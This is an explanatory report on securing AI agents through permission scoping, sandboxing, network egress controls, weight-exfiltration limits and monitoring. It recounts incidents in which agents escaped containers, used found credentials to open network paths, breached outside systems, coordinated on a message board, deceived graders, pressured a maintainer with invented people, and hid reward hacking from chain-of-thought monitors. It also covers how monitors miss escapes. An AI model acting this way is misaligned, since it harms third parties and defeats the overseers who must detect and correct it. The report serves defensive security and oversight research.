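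The researchers also wrote policies by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 permissions, or about 96.5%, but only 28 of the 48 policies matched completely. Most of the differences were permissions that the generated policies left out, which would be more likely to break a tool than to expose a system.

AgentBound then enforces the policy by running each server in a container. It stopped nine attacks in which a server tried to reach files, commands or addresses outside its policy, and added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation. It couldn't stop misuse of a permission the server needed. In one test, a malicious server's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which the agent could do through a service it already had permission to use.

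Tasks are harder to predict than tools. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small model to read a task description and choose which of 15 permissions the agent should get. The tasks came from a set of 600 describing work at a fictional company with six departments. Noyan measured how much each method reduced an agent's unnecessary exposure, giving more weight to dangerous permissions such as reading databases.

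Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Having the model also choose permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. However, about 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and these losses count toward the 84.4%. Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be ready for use only if this happened in fewer than 10% of tasks, so it was not ready. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

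The results are encouraging for office work whose purpose is clear from the request. They are weaker evidence for debugging, where the task description may be only a report that something is broken. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description might also cause the model to grant too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the same concern, and adds that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the drawbacks of these systems, including wrongly denied requests and the burden on users.

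A company can remove a lot of unnecessary access without predicting a task exactly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An emergency might require some of the other 99%, but an engineer can often say what a repair will not need. For example, an agent fixing a crashed job rarely has to copy finished weights or change the monitoring system.

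The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should simultaneously have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Developers can check for that combination without knowing what the agent will do, but the rule would exclude many useful agents, including one that reads public documentation, edits private code and downloads libraries.

For everything else, an agent can start with a narrow grant and ask for more. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. However, if a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a day and 21% of them needed an extra permission, its staff would have to judge at least 2,100 requests a day. Software could approve the harmless requests, such as one to read another log from which the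 software had removed the keys, and leave the rest to people.

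## Isolating execution and closing network paths

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with the accounts a company gives it. They help much less if the agent's code breaks out of the machine it runs on or finds a network connection that nobody meant to leave open. Sandboxes are the main defense against breakouts, and egress controls are the main defense against unintended connections, but OpenAI's agents got past both in July 2026.

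### What a sandbox shares with its host

Every program relies on the operating system's kernel to open files, use memory and send network traffic. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel does this work.

A standard container, such as one made with Docker, gives a program its own view of the files and the network but uses the host machine's kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel can take control of the host and everything else running on it.

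A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that sits between the container and the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's requests itself, so the container has far fewer ways to attack the host's kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026) writes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for securing agents on clusters, that this slows programs that make many such requests.

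A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor isolates it from the host. An attacker who controls that kernel still needs another flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. A confidential container adds a protected area of the processor that even the hypervisor can't read.

| Type of sandbox | Example | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container | Docker | The kernel | Weak isolation |
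| User-space kernel | gVisor | The kernel, but only for requests the extra layer passes on | Slower for programs that make many requests to the kernel |
| Virtual machine | Kata Containers | The hardware and the software that manages virtual machines | Harder to deploy, and harder for an agent to work with anything on the host |
| Confidential container | CoCo | The hardware | Needs special processors and is the least compatible with existing software |

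Lu and colleagues count 37 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10. They count one for user-space kernels. The gap probably overstates the difference in security, since Docker has many more users and more people looking for its flaws. But the counts support the view that a smaller shared surface gives an attacker less to exploit.

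Lu and colleagues rate confidential containers as the most secure of the four, but the extra protection mostly keeps a container's contents safe from a compromised host. A company worried about its own agent needs to protect the host from the agent, and an ordinary virtual machine already provides most of that protection.

They also consider virtual machines impractical in cloud environments, because deploying them requires high privileges. That is a real obstacle for a customer who rents machines, but much less of one for an AI developer that runs its own clusters. OpenAI began requiring small virtual machines throughout its research container service on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

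A sandbox that several sessions share can carry planted text or stolen keys from one session to the next. Starting a fresh sandbox for each session takes time, and engineers will reuse old ones if the wait is too long. Podala Narasimha describes software that shortens the wait by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running.

The right choice also depends on who will supervise the agent. Anthropic uses gVisor for its claude.ai chat service (Willison, 2026). For Cowork, its desktop agent, it originally ran the whole agent in a full virtual machine with access only to a folder the user had selected. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to recognize a dangerous command.

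A sandbox or permission check must also take effect before any untrusted material runs. Claude Code used to process settings from a project folder before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision.

### Direct and indirect routes to the internet

Even a perfect virtual machine does not restrict the network connections its owner allows. Owners usually start by blocking all outgoing traffic and then permit particular destinations. The rules generally have to identify these destinations by domain name, because the IP addresses of outside services change.

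In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can connect to DNS, its model and a gateway. The gateway passes approved requests to tools, which hold the credentials and make any changes to the cluster. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually have no outside access. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well this design resists attacks or how much it slows the agent.

Blocking an environment's direct internet access doesn't isolate it if it can reach another system that is online. Suppose a sandbox can contact only the company's internal package store and log collector. The package store downloads software from public sites, and the log collector sends alerts through an outside messaging service. Both are possible routes out, even though the sandbox's own network rules show no internet access.

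Whether an agent can use such a route depends on which requests the service in the middle will carry out. A package store is an unusually good relay because it is designed to fetch things from the internet on request. Even a legitimate, well-run service can act as a relay if it has a flaw, or a function that its owners had not considered from an attacker's point of view.

A security team can check for indirect routes out of a sandbox by listing everything the sandbox can contact, then everything those systems can contact, and continuing until the list stops growing. If the list includes an outside address, the sandbox may have a way out. The team can then disconnect the intermediate service from either the sandbox or the internet. If a package store is disconnected from the internet, someone has to load approved packages in advance, and agents will sometimes lack a library they need.

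Companies also have to keep agents from changing these network rules. On July 19, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's cloud environment used credentials they found there to set up public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. This potentially exposed some internal research systems to the internet. The original rules were correct, but the agents had gained enough authority to open new paths into the network.

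### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI made its first changes in the days after it discovered its agents' role in the break-in. Besides requiring virtual machines, it initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research containers. It deleted the containers' private links to the web cache that some agents had used to get online in May and prevented anyone from creating new internet-facing load balancers. It blocked access to the package store, then removed the store from this environment.

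The technical report of August 26 describes a more permanent architecture, designed on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine. OpenAI lists the parts of this architecture under "Changes made" headings, but its wording shows that work on several of them was still in progress. The table follows OpenAI's wording.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
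| Removing the package store from the research container service | Done in July |
| Running high-risk or untrusted model code in virtual machines | In force |
| Separate network controls for that code, at the sandbox and across the cluster | In force |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a cache that some tasks need | In force |
| Preventing workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits | In force |
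| Restricting outgoing traffic from all research clusters to approved destinations | Under way |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing the other shared services | Under way |
| Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to test these limits | First assessments under way, tools in development |

The two unfinished network measures matter most for indirect routes. Until OpenAI has dealt with all its shared services, an agent might find another one that provides a route, as the package store did. The company itself concluded that cutting direct internet access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services".

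The cache is a deliberate exception, and probably the part of the design that most needs testing. A cache that returns only saved copies of pages gives an agent little opportunity to send anything out, whereas one that fetches live pages has to make requests to outside sites on the agent's behalf. OpenAI allows live fetching case by case for other research work, under the same security controls.

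OpenAI plans repeated tests because engineers constantly change a large system, and settings that were correct can stop being correct. Several changes that each look harmless can combine over a few weeks to create a security gap.

Anthropic had already begun similar work in April 2026, when its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other projects, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. Internal services also had to verify each other's identity before communicating.

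After the July incidents, Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models try to break out of them. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox.

### When several layers fail together

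OpenAI wants each of its security goals to rest on several overlapping, independent controls. A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows how much their independence matters.

Suppose an agent must get past three layers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand.

Now suppose that all three layers rely on one shared service, which fails one time in twenty, and that they all fail whenever it does. The layers then fail together at least one time in twenty, however good each one is in other respects. If they still fail independently one time in ten while the service is working, the total is

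0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

The shared service has made a complete failure about fifty times more likely.

Adding another layer of the same kind barely helps. A fourth layer that also fails one time in ten leaves the overall failure rate at about 5% if it depends on the same service, but lowers it to about 0.5% if it doesn't. A company that wants to improve its defenses should find out what its existing layers have in common before adding more.

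The common element may be a service, an administrator's account that can change every layer, or a configuration file they all read. OpenAI's two levels of network control would lose much of their value if a single stolen credential could switch off both. Layers can also share a mistaken assumption. Anthropic found that its cybersecurity tests had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Safeguards such as explicit limits in the prompt and checks that the sandbox was sealed would have compensated for a mistake in that configuration.

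The calculation is also too optimistic about agents because it treats a breach as one attempt that has to beat every layer at once. If 1,000 agents each make an independent attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Agents can also build on earlier progress. One may find a way past the first layer and leave instructions that let another start at the second, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. Layers therefore work best if defenders repair the first breach before any agent can build on it.

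### Keeping model weights from leaving

Network controls can protect model weights even after other defenses fail, because the files are so large. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold its model weights. A thief would have to either send an unusual amount of data at once, which security systems could detect and block, or send it slowly enough to leave plenty of time for detection.

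If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them out in about 27 minutes, while one of 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days. The slower connection can still carry roughly 200,000 words of plain text every second, so a limit that greatly slows theft may be tolerable for a service that mainly sends text. A service that sends images or video would need much more bandwidth.

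*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a limit on the total data leaving a data center works regardless of the method of attack. If only 10 gigabytes leave, an attacker can have stolen at most 10 gigabytes. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its legitimate traffic and set a tighter limit. The paper suggests the strictest limits for the most capable models. These models would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user.

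*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that thieves can compress model weights, so a company should base its limit on the smallest useful copy. If thieves shrank the files to a quarter of their size, the 18 days in the example would become less than five.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on volume with fixed formats for outgoing messages, and letting an inference server send messages only in response to incoming requests. A compromised server then can't start sending data by itself, although an outside accomplice could still send it requests.

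These measures are easier to apply to inference servers, which do one predictable job, than to research clusters, where agents and engineers constantly move code, data and partly trained models. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025 but said setting them up had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems. It also requires two people to authorize access to weights, and it has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights.

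Bandwidth limits do little to protect small secrets such as keys, which are short enough to send under any practical limit. The limits also don't prevent a rogue deployment inside the company, because an agent can run an unauthorized copy on the company's own machines without sending the weights outside.

### Escape and exposure

An agent escapes when it breaks through a barrier, and is exposed to the internet when there was never a barrier, whether by mistake or by choice. OpenAI's July break-in began with an escape, but most of the other incidents that companies reported that summer were exposures.

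After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organization's systems. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were online, although Anthropic had written in the prompt that they were not.

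The models then used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. One of them scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. When Anthropic contacted the affected organizations, the two it reached had not noticed anything.

In August, while preparing files for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Among them was a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had therefore not noticed the January break-in, the earliest of the four, for about seven months.

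Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding a break-in. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The open connection should have been far easier to find than the break-ins. A short program that tried to reach an outside site from inside the test environment could have revealed it on the first run. This check wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI's containers, which had no direct connection, so companies also have to trace indirect routes.

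Meta disclosed its own case on August 5. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently" given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg and questioned Meta's "sandboxing and containment architecture". By Meta's account, however, the test environment was already connected to the internet, so the model did not have to break through containment to get access.

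OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular because the test's fictional target happened to have the same name. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape".

Irregular says the disclosures all refer to the same issue, in a single test scenario whose fictional company name matched a real domain. That fits OpenAI's account and one of Anthropic's incidents, but Anthropic says its other incidents from July involved different scenarios. In all of Anthropic's cases, the broader cause was that the model had internet access despite being told in the prompt that it didn't.

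The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that agents could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a human attacker. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

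In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to.

The institute's rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. The institute gave every run internet access and counted lesser actions, such as trying to get around an outside service's request limits. Anthropic counted break-ins, in a much larger and more varied set of runs. The institute's task was also very hard, and an error in some of its prompts led agents to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules.

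Preventing sandbox escapes and closing open network connections require different fixes. Stronger virtual machines would not have helped at Irregular, where the models only had to use a connection that was already open. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should be kept outside the sandbox. Testers should also check that each task has a solution and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

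### Why an instruction is not a boundary

In its prompt, Anthropic wrongly described Claude's environment as having no internet access. A model that believed this description had reason to treat every real system it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic now recommends phrasing such limits as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the network is misconfigured.

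Even a clear instruction works only if the agent reads it, understands how it applies and follows it, whereas a blocked connection stops the traffic whatever the agent concludes. The UK institute's prompt named the networks agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI. It didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet, and some used it against people outside the exercise.

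Models also differ in how they respond to the same kind of information. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 gave up its attack only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An outsider who plants text can also try many versions until one overrides the original instruction. Podala Narasimha therefore starts from the principle that "the model is not a security boundary" and treats instructions as good practice.

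OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness could cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. This is the best argument for taking instructions more seriously, as few changes to a sandbox are likely to achieve as much for so little money.

The result is preliminary, and OpenAI hasn't published the underlying rates. Its report mentions the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the harness together, so outsiders can't tell how much the instructions contributed. Explicit rules also had a large effect in Anthropic's Siren tests, but it varied by model, from roughly threefold to 25-fold.

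OpenAI's message board had 1,200 agents on it in July, and even a hundredfold reduction might have left about a dozen. A firewall is still necessary when fewer agents test it. As Anthropic wrote in May about automated approvals for Claude Code, "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate."

Instructions and boundaries work well together, because instructions reduce the number of attempts and boundaries limit what the remaining ones can do. The UK institute concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". But Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without internet access, since real attackers have it. Evaluators have to leave part of the boundary open in those tests, so safety depends much more on clear instructions and on someone noticing quickly when an agent ignores them.

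## Monitoring what agents do

An agent that repairs training jobs needs permissions that would also let it damage them, so someone has to notice if it does. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a company usually runs ordinary security and network monitoring, and also has a language model read the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

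### Infrastructure events, actions and reasoning

| Source of evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure events: logins, network traffic, changes of privilege | An account or machine doing something unusual, whoever is behind it | Harm done with a permission the account normally uses, and the reason for any event | Automated rules, then security staff |
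| The agent's actions: commands, tool calls and outputs | What the agent did, and in what order | The purpose of an action that could be innocent, and anything done outside the recorded tools | Another AI model, then engineers or security staff |
| The chain of thought | What the agent was trying to do, sometimes before it acts | Whatever the model doesn't write down | Another AI model, then safety researchers |

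When the repair agent uses a colleague's storage token, the storage system's log shows a valid login from a machine that has never used that token before. A security team with only this log would probably suspect a thief. The record of the agent's actions shows that it read the configuration file that held the token and then opened the storage. The chain of thought might show that the agent knew whose token it was.

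Infrastructure monitoring doesn't depend on the harness, so it still works after an agent has broken out of its sandbox or when a thief uses the agent's key from somewhere else. It produced all the alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated between June 27 and July 19 because, according to OpenAI, its reasoning monitors were not running on those tests.

Monitoring of actions is newer and less uniform. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) listed automatic checks of Claude Code sessions and proposed code changes separately from security monitoring. It also included informal monitoring, where employees notice something odd while using the model.

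An agent's actions alone can be surprisingly uninformative. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the least protected version, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only as DERWENT.

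These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, perhaps because a long series of odd commands is easier to spot than a single one.

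### Checking an action first or reporting it afterward

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called auto-review, in which another model checks each command that needs elevated permissions before it runs and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

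That is promising, but the experiments were preliminary, and the reviewer only sees commands that need elevated permissions. Agents built their first message board with a credential OpenAI had given them, so the reviewer might never have seen those messages. An unattended test also has no user to ask, so the reviewer would have had to either block doubtful commands or let them through.

OpenAI adds that its production safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the ExploitGym sessions as unsafe. This is weak evidence that the safeguards can detect agents going out of bounds, because the whole test consisted of dangerous cybersecurity work and they would presumably have flagged the agents that stayed within bounds too.

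Reviewing commands before they run has to be very accurate because agents take so many actions. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a random 0.5% of commands, about 63% of harmless 200-command sessions will have at least one command blocked. A company can reduce interruptions by reviewing only the riskiest commands, but it will then miss harm that an agent does through a series of ordinary ones.

An alert sent after an action doesn't interrupt work, but it can easily come too late. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. By 05:04, they had posted live credentials from Hugging Face's servers on their own message board. An alert sent 30 minutes after the upload would have arrived about a minute after they had posted the credentials. Advance review is therefore most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending out a key or a copy of the weights.

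### Coverage and speed

A monitor's coverage is the share of agents' activity that it reads. A company can have very good coverage and still detect break-ins late. When Anthropic searched 481 million past transcripts, the earliest break-in was already months old. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

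OpenAI had the opposite problem in July. Its infrastructure alerts could reach on-call staff quickly, but it was not monitoring the reasoning of the agents that caused the trouble, which were taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on agents that worked for its engineers. It already monitored reasoning in many of its main training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents.

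Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessors examine how much consequential activity a developer's monitors cover, how reliably they flag harmful behavior, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. The number of flags strongly affects how well staff can review them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 200,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they give the following alerts each day:

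- True alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alerts: 199,980 × 0.005 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in 57 is real, and the monitor still misses two harmful sessions a day.

An alert comes in every 85 seconds on average. If each takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs about 255 hours of work a day, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts, including weekends. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next alert too.

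A company can have a slower, more careful model check the alerts before a person sees them, much as Claude did in Anthropic's search. Suppose this model dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones.

| Per day | Monitor alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 17 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 25% |
| Harmful sessions missed | 2 | 3 |
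| Staff time at 15 minutes per alert | 255 hours | 17 hours |

Three people could now do the work of 32, but the system would miss one more harmful session each day. The second check also takes fairly little compute, since it reads about 1,000 sessions instead of 200,000. However, it should run on a different model, since a copy of the first model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

An automatic pause saves the wait for a reviewer, but its cost depends on how much it stops. Pausing each flagged session in the example would interrupt 1,000 harmless sessions a day, or one in 200, which many companies could tolerate. Pausing the whole job that a session belongs to would be far more disruptive. If the sessions are divided among 200 training jobs with 1,000 sessions each, and false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless job gets through the day without one is

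0.995^1000 ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. Nearly every job would stop every day. A company that wants to pause whole jobs automatically has to reserve this for its most reliable alarms.

Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep raises a related objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that being able to detect misbehavior in one agent's record "is not the same as operational alerting across millions of them". Küsters concludes that such monitoring offers little practical protection. The distinction is important, and OpenAI's published accounts don't really address it. But the conclusion seems too strong, because a good enough second check can make the number of alarms manageable.

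### OpenAI's expanded program

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools, but for now the strict requirement leaves out weaker models, even though a weak model with a powerful credential can do a lot of damage.

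Despite their name, these monitors also read the agent's actions and look for suspicious sequences. They search for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

OpenAI is also extending its infrastructure monitoring. It wants the same basic records of logins, network traffic and administrative changes across all its research systems, with additional sensors on the machines themselves. It is adding tripwires, which are decoys, such as fake credentials, that alert staff when someone touches them. Tripwires should produce few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, although an agent searching widely for a fault might set one off innocently.

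OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could keep acting for an hour after the flag, plus any time it acted before the monitor noticed.

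Under this rule, staff now need a reason to let the activity continue rather than a reason to stop it. That is a substantial improvement on June 27, when on-call staff advised that the evaluation could go on. But a responder in the same position might still call an accurate alert a false positive because it came from a hacking test. The rule will work much better if OpenAI defines "false positive" to exclude real violations that have an explanation.

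### Whether the new monitoring would have caught the July break-in

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timeline in its technical report is consistent with this claim. A Hugging Face server first returned internal secrets to an agent at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and several earlier events should have looked suspicious.

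| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild of the package store | July 8, 00:06 | 77 |
| An agent starts the new message board | July 8, 16:01 | 61 |
| Agents run code in a customer's application on Modal | July 9, 08:30 | 44 |
| An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | 19 |

The clearest sign of the coming attack was the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, less than a day before the breach. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on the monitor reacting to the earlier events.

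The monitor would have had many chances to raise an alert, since 53 agents posted on the board in its first three hours. If it had a 10% chance of catching each agent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert would have been 99.6%. The true figure would be lower, because the agents ran mostly on one model and may have escaped notice for the same reasons. But they wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI describes their chains of thought as "highly explicit" even about attempts to deceive the automated grader.

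Hindsight is a more serious problem for the claim, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. A monitor adjusted like this should do well on the July records, so its success there is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

OpenAI also doesn't publish the monitor's false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the page would have been the only one that night or one of a hundred.

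A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood on July 7, when the cybersecurity tests resumed. The training runs in May, during which agents built their first message board, may also provide evidence, because OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many such runs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it monitored these runs. If it did, the monitors either missed the board or raised alerts that led to nothing.

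OpenAI is probably right that the current system would have paged someone in time. It is much less certain that this person would have stopped the tests, since the June alert also came well before the breach.

The responder would also have needed to understand correctly what the agents were doing. Fortune (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that AI analysis of the incident's records was often wrong or missing key details. Fortune takes this as a sign that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a very effective defense. That inference is only partly fair, because explaining the motives of hundreds of agents is harder than flagging one that writes about stolen credentials. But a responder with 30 minutes to judge an alert will probably rely on an AI summary, and could dismiss a real attack if the summary is wrong.

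### What written reasoning leaves out

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called reading models' reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that the opportunity is indeed fragile.

Training can teach a model to keep misconduct out of its reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%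 to 36.4%.

Suppose the model produced 100 hacks early in the run, and that number grew in proportion to the signs of hacking. By the end, it would have risen to 126, and the number of hacks the model left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement in the model's behavior.

In a comparable run without this visibility into the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer that finds misconduct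 by reading a model's reasoning will want to train it away, but training that acts on the reasoning itself may make the misconduct harder to find that way next time.

Models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best model AISI had tested before could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes. Developers can no longer assume that a hard step will leave written traces for a monitor to check. This doesn't mean that Astra could plan a break-in without writing anything down, since long tasks involve much more than one calculation.

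Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do it without instructions. Developers may not discover this skill until long after they release a model. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have very strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that measures this didn't exist when the model came out.

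Monitoring teams also need to know how models behave when nobody is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether a monitor is present, although a model that suspects a test can still behave normally.

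It is hard to measure how well a monitor works. Developers usually stage opportunities to misbehave and count how many attempts the monitor catches, but a model that recognizes the setup may behave better than it would in real work. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that result is also less reassuring if the model guessed what the tests were for.

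Some of this awareness never appears in the written reasoning, and it is becoming more common. An internal measure put it at 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5, cheema notes.

Even the reasoning a model writes out can mislead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took the reasoning at face value would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. Other companies' models gave similar results.

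AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews in May to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, some of the changes had come faster than AISI anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a similar judgment from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI attributes the change to rising capability, not to the design of its newer models or to direct training pressure on their reasoning.

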